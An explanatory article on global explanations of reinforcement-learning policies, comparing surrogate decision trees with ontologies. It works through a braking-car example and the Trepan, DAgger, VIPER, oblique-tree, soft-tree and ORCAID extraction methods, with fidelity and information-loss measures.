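# Explaining a whole neural network policy: decision trees, ontologies and what each leaves out

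## What is a global explanation of a neural network policy?

A global explanation of a neural network policy is a human-readable description of how the policy behaves in every situation it might encounter. A policy is the rule an artificial agent uses to choose its actions. A neural network policy takes a list of numbers describing the situation and computes an action through layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of learned weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can check each calculation, but doing so reveals very little about when, for example, a car it controls will brake. Researchers therefore look for something simpler that people can read instead of the network.

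A global explanation can take the form of a decision tree or an ontology. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Most people can follow a small one at first sight, though it usually chooses a different action from the network in some situations. An ontology is a formal statement of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. Ontologies are known for covering their domain thoroughly and for being hard to understand without training in logic.

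### Policies, states and returns

Most neural network policies are trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the description of the situation that the agent receives, usually a list of features such as positions and speeds. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one full run of the task. Many formulations give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

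A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, written π(s) = a. A stochastic policy assigns each state a probability for every available action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In a small game, that policy could be a table with one row per state. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a table cannot be used for large or continuous state spaces. Engineers then use a neural network instead. A person can read a table, even a long one, but needs some further step to understand the network, because it is neither a list of cases nor a stated rule.

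### The braking example

The whole comparison uses one small example. A car's sensors measure its speed x and the gap y to whatever is ahead. Both range from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely, so the states are spread evenly over a unit square. The policy has two actions, braking and not braking. After training, the network brakes exactly when x is greater than y.

On a plot with speed on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, the network brakes below the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the car is fast for the gap it has, and does not brake above it. For example, it brakes at a speed of 0.7 and a gap of 0.2, but not at a speed of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4.

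Real policies rarely have a rule this short, but the example is useful because we know the true rule and can check an explanation against it. An engineer who has only the network's weights does not know that the rule is "x greater than y", so we can judge an explanation by how much of that rule it would reveal to them.

### Local and global explanations

A global explanation describes an agent's overall strategy or behaviour, whereas a local explanation accounts for its decision in a specific state. Amitai and Amir (2024) make this distinction in *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the car brakes at a speed of 0.7 and a gap of 0.2. A local explanation is that the gap was small for that speed, while a global explanation is that the car brakes whenever speed exceeds the gap.

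A local method, such as a saliency map, marks the pixels of an image that drove a single action. A global method, such as VIPER, covers the whole policy. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes VIPER as training a decision tree to imitate a network, which condenses the policy into one readable tree. Definitions differ on how much an explanation must cover to count as global. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a systematic review of 189 studies, accepts a method as global if it reveals the agent's overall behaviour and so lets a person understand it in multiple states. The handbook entry *Global vs Local Explanations* requires a way to interpret any possible decision of the model, and adds that such explanations are quite hard to achieve. A person who has to answer for the agent needs an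 explanation that meets this stricter standard.

Such an overseer wants a global explanation mainly to predict how the policy will behave in untested states. Bekkemoen includes this in the definition of explainable AI, along with how a system works and its strengths and weaknesses. High returns in training are not enough to predict this behaviour. The return may omit costs that appear only in deployment, because nobody managed to express them mathematically, and testing every possible situation is infeasible. Rachum and colleagues propose two example agents for a benchmark they are still planning. One is trained to cool a data centre in summer and then deployed in winter. The other is trained to set traffic lights in off-peak traffic and then has to handle rush hour. Neither has a bug in its code. Summer test runs would not show what the cooling agent does in January, but a person with an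 accurate explanation of the entire policy could look up the cold states in advance.

Developers, end-users and regulators also want explanations so they can find out why an agent fails, decide whether to trust it, or hold someone accountable. A local explanation may be enough for a passenger who asks about one sudden stop, but it gives the overseer no grounds for conclusions about the next one.

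Even a perfect global explanation of a policy doesn't cover what happens after the policy acts. A policy of this type reacts only to the current state, so the explanation covers only which action follows from which state. Bekkemoen points out that inspecting an inherently readable agent does not reveal the short-term or long-term consequences of its actions. In the example, a reader can use the rule "brake when x exceeds y" to predict every press of the brake, but not whether the car stops in time, because that also depends on the tyres, road and mass, which the rule doesn't include.

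### Surrogates and policies that are readable by design

An engineer can make a policy explainable in two ways. The first, called intrinsic explainability, is to restrict the policy from the start to a form people understand, such as a decision tree or a short program. The second, called post-hoc explanation, is to train an opaque network for performance and then apply a separate method to explain it. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, uses these terms for the two approaches and cites decision trees as an example of the intrinsic kind.

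A decision tree can be the policy itself or a surrogate, which is a simpler model trained to imitate the network and read in its place. If the tree is the policy, the explanation cannot be wrong about the agent, because it is the same thing that chooses the agent's actions. With a surrogate, the network still chooses the actions, so the tree may misdescribe them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent's policy into a surrogate tree meant to replicate it faithfully, then uses the tree to describe the agent's behaviour.

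Running the agent on a tree from the start would remove the risk of a mismatch, with little loss of performance on some tasks. Bekkemoen reports competitive performance from readable policies in environments where the state consists of a few meaningful features. The approach is much harder to apply to images because the pixels must first be turned into features, and if a neural network does this, that part of the system remains opaque. In complex environments, the tree can also grow too deep to read. Surrogates have the practical advantage of leaving the network unchanged. An overseer who inherits a trained agent that performs satisfactorily can often fit a surrogate from only a record of states and the actions the agent took in them.

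Milani and colleagues warn that a model trained by imitation relies only on the states and actions in that record, so it may not be robust in novel situations. They add that however well the surrogate performs, the explanation is the approximate model, not the original policy. The surrogate has the least evidence about states nobody has tried, which are the ones the overseer most wants explained.

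### The decision tree

A decision tree starts with a single test at its root. Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which specifies an action. In some designs, the leaves instead hold probabilities over actions or estimates of future return, which are used to choose the action. Each test splits a region of the state space in two, and each leaf corresponds to one of the final regions. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from root to leaf. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so a tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024.

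A robotics group at Georgia Tech gives about the smallest possible example, a decision tree with one test for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tree moves the cart right if it is left of centre and left otherwise. The group remarks that this tree is very easy to understand but would not do very well, and that a neural network does well using matrix arithmetic that people can't understand.

A similar tree for the braking car needs one test and two leaves:

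```
Is the gap below 0.5?
   yes -> brake
   no  -> do not brake
```

Anyone can use this tree without instruction, but some of its predictions are wrong. At a speed of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4, where the car is slow and has room to spare, the tree predicts braking but the network does not brake. At a speed of 0.9 and a gap of 0.6, the network brakes but the tree predicts that it will not. The tree does not use speed at all, so a reader who relied on it would conclude that speed has no effect on whether the car brakes.

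More tests would help, but an ordinary decision tree compares only one feature at a time with a fixed number. On the plot, each test is a horizontal or vertical cut, while the network's boundary is diagonal. An explanation's vocabulary is the set of features or concepts it may use. Here, the vocabulary contains speed and gap but nothing that compares the two.

How readable a tree is depends on whether the reader wants to understand one decision or the whole policy. A person can explain one decision by following a single path, which takes at most ten answers even in the tree with 1,024 leaves. To learn what the policy does everywhere, they must take in all the leaves at once. A tree can therefore be a very good local explanation even when it is too big to serve as a global one.

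### The ontology

In computer science, an ontology is an artefact that somebody designs for a purpose, whereas in philosophy ontology is the study of what exists. Gruber's encyclopedia entry *Ontology* (2009) defines the computer science kind as a set of representational primitives for modelling a domain. These are typically classes, attributes and relationships, with information about their meaning and constraints on their consistent use. Critics of Gruber's older and more famous definition, "explicit specification of a conceptualization", have complained that "conceptualization" is less clear than "ontology" itself. *What is an Ontology?* (2018) calls definitions of this type an "intellectual placebo" and proposes a plainer one, in which an ontology is a document with a vocabulary for some domain and a logical theory, made up of axioms and definitions, which together let a competent user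 work out the intended interpretation. This definition only requires that competent users can interpret the ontology, so other people may not be able to.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, illustrate the parts of an ontology with a university. The concepts are Person, Researcher and Professor. The core of the ontology is a hierarchy in which every Professor is a Researcher and every Researcher is a Person. This "every C is a D" relation is called subsumption and written C ⊑ D. Other relations connect individuals, such as when one person collaborates with another or has another as supervisor. Axioms are statements that exclude interpretations the designer did not intend. They include "every researcher is a person with a PhD title", and the rule that if a professor supervises a junior researcher, the junior researcher cannot also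 supervise the professor. Most ontologies use some description logic, which belongs to a family of formal languages designed to keep automated reasoning manageable. People often view an ontology as a diagram with boxes for concepts and arrows for relations.

For the braking car a small ontology could look like this:

```
PhysicalObject
 |-- Vehicle  -- hasSpeed --> a number from 0 to 1
 |            -- hasGap ----> a number from 0 to 1
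 |-- Obstacle
```

The ontology's axioms could state that every Vehicle and every Obstacle is a PhysicalObject, and that each Vehicle has exactly one speed and one gap. A written definition would explain that hasGap gives the distance from a Vehicle to the nearest Obstacle ahead. An axiom stating that nothing is both a Vehicle and an Obstacle would be wrong, because a lorry in front is both. Leaving that axiom out would not assert that something is both. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (2023) explains that ontologies in the standard web language treat whatever does not follow from the axioms as unknown, not false.

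### Describing a policy and describing its domain

The diagram includes vehicles, speeds, gaps and obstacles, but not braking. Adding a concept called Brake would not change much, because the diagram would still not connect states to actions. The tree describes what the network does, though with mistakes, while the ontology by itself describes only the domain in which the network acts.

Suppose an engineer replaces the network with one that brakes only when speed is more than twice the gap, or one that never brakes. A tree fitted to the new network would be different, but the ontology would stay the same, since vehicles still have speeds and gaps. An explanation that stays the same whatever the policy does cannot, on its own, help anyone predict what the policy will do.

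A reader also cannot assume that the network uses the ontology's concepts internally. The braking network, for example, may contain nothing that corresponds to Obstacle. Gruber treats an ontology as a language for communicating with an agent, and notes that the agent need not encode its own knowledge in those terms.

An author could add another axiom that describes the policy exactly, such as "every Vehicle whose speed exceeds its gap brakes". But someone would first have to discover that rule in the network, which is the hard part of explanation. The logic only provides a way to write the rule down, and only if the chosen language can express a comparison between two numbers.

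The tree has the opposite limitation. Its single test uses "gap" only as a label, and nothing in the tree records that a gap is a distance or that the thing at the far end may be a pedestrian. Readers have to supply this from general knowledge, which is easy with a car but may not be with a chemical plant.

### Where recent surveys place the two forms

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning have no agreed classification, and they place decision trees in different categories. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, sorts methods by what they explain and puts trees among those that explain a whole policy. That group has four branches: readable policies, summaries of behaviour, human-readable descriptions of the task, and visual analysis. Trees are the most common surrogate, with 17 of the 34 works. Milani and colleagues reserve "policy-level" for accounts of long-term behaviour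 and put trees under feature importance, because a tree shows which features led to each action. Saulières replies that such a method mainly produces a readable form of the policy, and that explanations of single actions follow from it. Saulières's classification better suits an overseer who intends to read the tree as a whole. Amitai and Amir's first type of global explanation covers readable representations of a policy or of the underlying decision process, meaning the states, actions, transitions and rewards that make up the task. None of these schemes has a separate category for ontologies. The closest is Saulières's human-readable description of the task, which lets a user understand what information the agent has, what it can do and how its environment behaves. Milani and colleagues leave out papers that explain only the environment, so their survey would exclude a pure domain ontology.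 The gap reflects a lack of research as well as the choice of categories. Confalonieri and Guizzardi cite an earlier survey's finding that work on combining symbolic knowledge with machine learning has almost overlooked reinforcement learning.

### The comparison to be tested

Decision trees are usually described as readable but lossy, and ontologies as complete but hard to read. Both descriptions need evidence. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that researchers in one line of work claim their tree policies are easier for people to interpret than black-box policies, but report no experiments with people. Confalonieri and Guizzardi caution that neither ontologies nor decision trees are automatically easy for people to understand.

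Specialists stop short of claiming that an ontology captures reality fully. Confalonieri and Guizzardi write that ontologies enable a "comprehensive description" of a domain, which is probably as close as the careful literature comes. In *Ontological realism*, Smith and Ceusters (2010) argue that scientific ontologies should represent reality as science describes it. But they deny that an ontology's terms match the kinds of thing that exist one to one, and they expect a science's errors to carry over into its ontology. Nicola Guarino, an early advocate of ontologies in computing, defined an ontology as giving an "explicit, partial account of a conceptualization", in the wording quoted by *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019). Even a full account of roads and vehicles would not be an account of the network.

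Testing the contrast takes more than one measure. Fidelity is the share of states on which the explanation predicts the same action as the network. The return gap is the return lost when the surrogate acts in the network's place. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, because fidelity counts every disagreement equally. The two-leaf tree's needless stop at low speed counts as much as its failure to brake at a speed of 0.9, though only the failure to brake is likely to end in a collision. Comprehensibility is how accurately and quickly people can use an explanation to answer questions about the policy, and only experiments with people can measure it.

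An ontology that specifies no actions makes no predictions, so it has no fidelity score. Comparing it with a tree requires a broader notion, information loss, which is whatever is true of the network's behaviour that a reader cannot recover from the explanation. The two-leaf tree loses the role of speed and only roughly preserves the role of the gap. The small ontology includes both quantities but not the rule.

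## How is a decision tree extracted from a neural network?

To extract a tree, an algorithm feeds states to the network, records the action the network computes for each, and fits a tree to these state-action pairs. Methods differ mainly in which states they use and what kinds of tests the tree may contain.

### Trepan

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced an early method, Trepan, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They designed it for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. Trepan uses only the network's answers, not its weights, so it works on any network and on other opaque models.

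An ordinary tree-learning algorithm starts with a fixed set of examples. Every test divides that set, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are chosen using few examples and are often poor. Trepan avoids this by generating new examples for the network to label, which is why Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle. In their experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

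To generate an example for a node of the tree, Trepan draws a random value for each feature, subject to the tests on the path to that node. It models each feature's distribution separately. This is harmless for the braking car, where speed and gap are independent, but in other domains it can produce impossible states. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) had this problem with a different random sampling method in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*. Their pendulum's state includes the sine and cosine of its angle, and two values drawn separately usually don't correspond to any angle.

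The algorithm also needs a score for how well a test separates the classes. The usual one is information gain, which is the reduction in entropy that the test brings about. Entropy measures how mixed a set of examples is. Karim and Zhou (2015) give both formulas in *X-TREPAN*, which extends Trepan to networks that output a number instead of a class:

```
Entropy(S)    = − Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)
Gain(S, test) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) × Entropy(Sᵥ)
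```

Here p(k) is the share of examples in the set S with label k, Sᵥ is the subset of S for which the test's result is v, and |S| is the number of examples in S. With two actions, entropy is 1 bit if both are equally common and 0 if only one occurs.

The braking network brakes in exactly half of all states, so the entropy before any test is 1 bit. Suppose the first test is "Is the gap below 0.5?" The network brakes in three quarters of the states where the answer is yes and in one quarter of those where it is no. Each side has an entropy of 0.811, so the gain is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. With a threshold of 0.1, the gain would be only 0.078, because the test would largely determine the decision for only a thin strip of states. A threshold of 0.5 gives the highest gain of any test on the gap, and the best test on speed gives the same gain. An algorithm that broke the tie in favour of the gap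 would produce the two-leaf tree described earlier.

That tree agrees with the network on 75 per cent of states. Adding the test "Is the speed above 0.5?" to its yes branch doesn't change this figure, but the test gains 0.311 bits within the branch because it separates out a region where the network always brakes. Information gain therefore measures progress that doesn't show up in a count of correct predictions.

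Trepan scores tests by gain ratio, a variant of information gain that corrects a bias towards tests with many possible answers. It then tries to extend the best test into an "m-of-n" test, which passes if at least m of its n conditions hold. For example, a medical tree might test whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms.

Most tree-learning algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. Trepan instead always expands the leaf with the most room for improvement, using this score:

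```
score = reach × (1 − fidelity)
```

Trepan scores a leaf by multiplying its reach by one minus its fidelity. Reach is the share of all examples that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those examples on which the tree agrees with the network. Both leaves of the two-leaf braking tree score 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A leaf where the network always brakes scores 0, so Trepan does not split it.

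This order matters because Trepan stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests to keep trees comprehensible, since matching a network closely can take a very large tree. On four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of test examples. For recognising protein-coding DNA, Trepan's trees averaged 10 tests and were 91.4 per cent accurate, while trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data averaged 155 tests and were 90.3 per cent accurate. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not test whether people understood the trees. A later variant, Trepan Reloaded, uses an ontology to guide the choice of tests.

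### Why a policy is harder to imitate than a classifier

A policy's action helps determine the next state, whereas a classifier's answer about one patient has no effect on which patient comes next. If a tree acts in the network's place, one mistake can lead it into states that were not in its training data, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

Suppose a tree has an error rate of ε on states from the network's own episodes, and each episode lasts T steps. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the tree would make about Tε mistakes per episode. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the expected number can be as high as T²ε, because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and the tree may then keep making mistakes until the episode ends. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and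 episodes of 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 mistakes and T²ε is 10.

So far, the states in the braking example have been drawn independently from the square, but in a moving car each state follows from the one before. The network brakes as soon as speed exceeds the gap, so its record contains few states where the car is going fast and almost touching the vehicle in front. If the tree brakes slightly too late, the car enters those states, which the tree has not learned to handle.

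Engelhardt and colleagues add that a record of a skilled agent's behavior can be a poor training set even when it contains plenty of data. An agent that balances a pole well spends nearly all its time with the pole almost upright, so those states far outnumber the rest. The agent also never visits the situations it has learned to avoid, so the tree doesn't learn how the network would handle them.

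These errors do not compound if people use the tree only to understand the network, because the network still chooses the actions. Even then, the tree is a poor guide to what the network does in states missing from the tree's training data.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' solution. It collects training states by letting the imitator act, but takes the correct actions from the expert. With a tree as the imitator and a network as the expert, it works as follows:

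1. Run the network, record the states it visits and its actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the network would have taken.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fit a new tree, and return to step 2.

If an early tree brakes too late, the next round's data includes the dangerous states it reached, labelled "brake". After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

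Ross and colleagues prove that, for suitable learning methods, the imitator's performance falls short of the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate on states that the imitators themselves reach, and u is the largest drop in performance that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

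### VIPER

DAgger in its basic form counts every disagreement with the network equally. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gives more weight to states where a wrong action is expensive. It relies on two quantities. V(s) is the return the network would collect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the return if the agent first takes action a and the network then takes over. The loss for a tree π̂ in state s is:

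```
loss(s, π̂) = V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))
```

The loss at a state is the return lost by following the tree instead of the network for one step. It is zero wherever the two agree. Bastani and colleagues prove that the average loss over the states the tree visits, multiplied by the length of the episode, is exactly the difference in return between the network and the tree.

Standard tree-learning algorithms are not built to minimise this loss, so VIPER changes the training data instead. It follows DAgger's loop, but before fitting each tree it redraws the data so that each state appears in proportion to a weight:

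```
weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a
```

The weight is the number of points the worst possible action in that state would lose. If a needless stop at a speed of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4 loses the car 1 point, and failing to brake at a speed of 0.9 and a gap of 0.6 loses 100, the second state will appear about 100 times as often as the first in the redrawn data. Training will then choose a small tree's few tests to get the second state right.

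Bastani and colleagues construct a task where counting disagreements with the best policy ranks other policies wrongly. An agent in a corridor can earn the largest reward by walking left and turning off just before the end, or a slightly smaller one by walking to the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy at only one step, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Always going right earns nearly the full reward, despite disagreeing at almost every step. VIPER's loss correctly ranks the policy that goes right higher.

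However, "always go right" would be a very poor explanation of the best policy, because it misdescribes almost everything that policy does. VIPER prioritizes return over fidelity when a small tree can't achieve both. That suited Bastani and colleagues, who wanted controllers that a computer could prove safe.

The theoretical guarantee applies to Q-DAgger, a related algorithm whose training loss is convex, meaning that it has no false minima where the search can get stuck. After enough rounds, Q-DAgger very probably produces at least one policy whose return gap is no more than the training loss multiplied by the length of the episode, plus a small extra term. Decision trees do not have a convex loss, so VIPER is a heuristic without this guarantee. Even for Q-DAgger, the guarantee is of little use if every available policy fits the network badly.

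The trees that Bastani and colleagues reported in 2018 varied enormously in size:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In Atari Pong, VIPER's tree used seven features, such as the ball's position, instead of screen pixels. It achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, whereas DAgger needed 7,967, so the weighting made the tree about ten times smaller. Still, a binary tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees have too many nodes for people to work through the computations themselves.

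The simplified Pong tree also had a fault, despite its perfect score. A verification program found that when the ball started near the edge, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) point out in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that VIPER and DAgger also need continued access to the network. Their method works from a fixed record and concentrates on states where the choice of action matters most, but it produces a weighted sum of features rather than a tree.

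### Oblique trees

All the braking trees so far approximate a diagonal boundary with horizontal and vertical cuts. An oblique tree can test several features at once by comparing their weighted sum with a threshold. A single such test, "Is speed minus gap above 0?", reproduces the braking network exactly.

Engelhardt and colleagues compared ordinary and oblique trees on seven control tasks, using a method similar to DAgger. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, an oblique tree of depth 2 met the official standard for solving the task, but ordinary trees failed to meet it even at depth 10. On the same task, *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) reports that VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves to come close to the return of an oblique tree with 32 leaves.

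The cost is that each test is harder to understand. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Engelhardt and colleagues solved it with one test, where x is position and v is velocity:

```
Is 0.3072x − 34.55v at most −0.1461?
   yes -> accelerate right
   no  -> accelerate left
```

The calculation is simple, but adding a position to a velocity gives a number with no direct physical meaning, and the tests for Lunar Lander combine up to eight such quantities. "Speed minus gap" is easy to read only because the example gives both features the same scale and equal weight.

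On six of the seven tasks, the oblique trees matched or beat the return of the networks they imitated. That is good for an engineer who wants to deploy the tree, but a tree that outscores its network must behave differently somewhere. In Mountain Car, the network's map of actions had odd patches in regions its episodes never visited, and the shallow trees smoothed them away. An overseer who used one of these trees to predict the network's actions in those patches would get the wrong answer.

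### Soft trees

A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no answer with a probability. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, give the probability of taking the right-hand branch at a node as:

```
p(right) = σ(β × (w·x + b))
```

Here w·x is a weighted sum of the features, and b shifts the threshold. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the probability changes near the boundary. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class or action. For example, a braking node could use speed minus gap as its weighted sum. With β at 20, the probability of braking would be 0.73 when speed exceeds the gap by 0.05, and almost 1 when speed exceeds it by 0.5.

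This smoothness lets engineers train a soft tree like a neural network, fixing its size in advance and adjusting all the weights together in small steps. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has to choose one test at a time, because a small change in a hard threshold usually changes no predictions and so doesn't show which direction is better.

Frosst and Hinton trained soft trees to recognise handwritten digits. A tree trained on the correct labels alone was 94.45 per cent accurate. Adding the network's predictions to the training targets raised this to 96.76 per cent, compared with 99.21 per cent for the network. Frosst and Hinton explain a decision by listing the tests along the most probable path. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every node in the tree. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*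 (2020) applied the technique to a cart-pole network, where both soft and ordinary trees matched the network's performance.

### What hardening loses

Engineers sometimes convert a soft tree into an ordinary one to make it easier to read. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) do this by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node, dividing the threshold by that weight, and replacing the probability with a yes or no. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

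Hardening can sharply reduce a tree's agreement with the network. Suppose training produces a braking node that tests whether 1.1 × speed − gap is above 0.05. Treated as a firm test, it agrees with the network on about 98 per cent of states. Hardening keeps only speed, which has the largest weight, so the test becomes "Is speed above 0.045?" The car now brakes at almost any speed, and agreement falls to 54 per cent. An ordinary tree reaches 75 per cent with one test. The hardened node does worse because the training never looked for the best single-feature threshold.

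In Silva and colleagues' experiments, hardening reduced the average return only from 500 to 499.5 in cart-pole, but from 97.9 to −88 in Lunar Lander. They trained these soft trees directly by trial and error instead of extracting them from a network, so the drop comes from hardening alone. The hardened trees still did better than ordinary trees fitted once to a record of the best agent's actions, which scored 66.3 in cart-pole and −280.9 in Lunar Lander. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), which introduces the alternative method SYMPOL, reports a much larger loss from hardening in cart-pole, from 500 to 128.

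Gradually sharpening the tests during training does not reliably solve the problem. *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* (2021) found that this also caused a significant drop in accuracy. A hardened tree is effectively a new surrogate, so engineers need to measure both its fidelity and its return again.

### Extraction in 2026

Many researchers still use the simplest procedure, which is to fit a tree to the states the network visits and the actions it takes in them. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits ordinary trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. At a maximum depth of 15, each agent's tree has about 1,800 tests. *ReShap* (2026) also fits its surrogates to the states the network visits, and adds scores for how much each feature influenced each action.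 Other researchers prune the tree after fitting it.

Ordinary trees are especially poorly suited to actions that are continuous, such as a force, because each leaf can output only one fixed value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree to a network that balanced a pole with smoothly varying forces. When the tree replaced the network, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other.

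*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines oblique tests with DAgger. It runs the network and groups the states the network visits into clusters. It then picks clusters at random, adds a little noise to their centres, and records the network's action at each resulting point. Clustering stops the most common situations from dominating the data, and the noise adds states slightly different from those the network usually visits.

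The algorithm next fits an oblique tree by trying many random cuts through the data and refining the best one if it is not accurate enough. Each leaf contains a formula that calculates the action as a weighted sum of features, and the algorithm drops features that contribute little. It then merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both well enough, which turns the tree into a short list of rules. Finally, the rules control the agent, the network labels the states where its actions differ significantly from those of the rules, and the process repeats.

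For a version of Mountain Car with continuous acceleration, ORCAID produced two rules that performed as well as the network. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4, the other sets it to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, and three oblique tests determine which applies. Across nine tasks, ORCAID generally matched or exceeded the returns of the other surrogates while using smaller models. Fidelity is measured here by the average squared difference between the network's action and the surrogate's, because two continuous actions are rarely identical.

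Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to rate how interpretable ORCAID's rules were, and left a study with people for future work. They tested ORCAID on states with at most 17 features and say larger problems may require reducing the number of features first. They sample only around states that the network or the rules reach, because sampling the whole state space becomes impractical as the number of features grows. For a cooling agent that has run only in summer, the rules would still give an action for a January state, but nobody would have checked that action against the network's.

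## What does the extracted tree leave out?

An extracted tree can fall short of its network in five ways, each of which needs a separate measure. It can predict a different action from the network's, or predict the same action without showing the probability the network gave it. It can collect a different return when it acts in the network's place. It can be wrong about states that nobody sampled. Even if all its predictions match the network's, it may reach them by a different computation.

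### Wrong actions

Fidelity is the usual measure of wrong actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write it as an average over a set of states S:

```
fidelity = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[tree(s) = network(s)], summed over the states s in S
```

The bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't.

The two-leaf braking tree has a fidelity of 75 per cent. A larger tree can follow the diagonal more closely with a staircase. It first splits the square by speed into k vertical strips of equal width, then tests in each strip whether the gap is below the strip's middle speed. Each strip needs two leaves, so the tree has 2k leaves.

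The staircase crosses the diagonal at the middle of each strip, which leaves two small triangles where the tree is wrong. Each triangle has a base and height of 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²). Adding up two triangles in each of k strips gives:

```
disagreement = k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)
```

One strip gives 25 per cent disagreement, four strips give 6.25 per cent, and 25 strips give 1 per cent. Halving the disagreement requires twice as many leaves.

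A fidelity of 75 per cent is only 25 points above what a tree can score without showing when the car brakes. The network brakes in half of all states, so a tree with a single leaf that always predicts braking scores 50 per cent.

### How much of the decision the tree conveys

Conditional entropy corrects for this. It measures the uncertainty about the network's action that remains once the reader knows which leaf a state belongs to:

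```
H(A | L) = − Σ p(ℓ) × Σ p(a | ℓ) × log₂ p(a | ℓ)
```

The first sum runs over the leaves and the second over the actions. p(ℓ) is the share of states that reach leaf ℓ, and p(a | ℓ) is the share of those states in which the network chooses action a. Subtracting H(A | L) from H(A), the entropy before the reader looks at the tree, gives the information the tree conveys.

The information a tree with one test conveys equals that test's information gain, so the two-leaf tree conveys only 0.19 of the 1 bit in the braking network's decision. With four strips, the tree has eight leaves. The smallest are wrong on a quarter of their states and the largest on one in 28. Averaged over all eight leaves, 0.32 bits of uncertainty about the decision remain, so the tree conveys 0.68 bits.

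| Strips | Leaves | Fidelity | Information conveyed (of 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 8 | 93.75% | 0.68 |
| 25 | 50 | 99% | 0.92 |

Extra tests can add information without adding fidelity. If both branches of the two-leaf tree also test whether the speed is above 0.5, the four-leaf tree still has a fidelity of 75 per cent, but it conveys 0.5 bits. Its prediction always matches the network's action in two leaves and matches it half the time in the other two, which would help an engineer choose what to test next. The engineer can see this difference only if each leaf shows the share of states in which the network brakes, not just the more common action.

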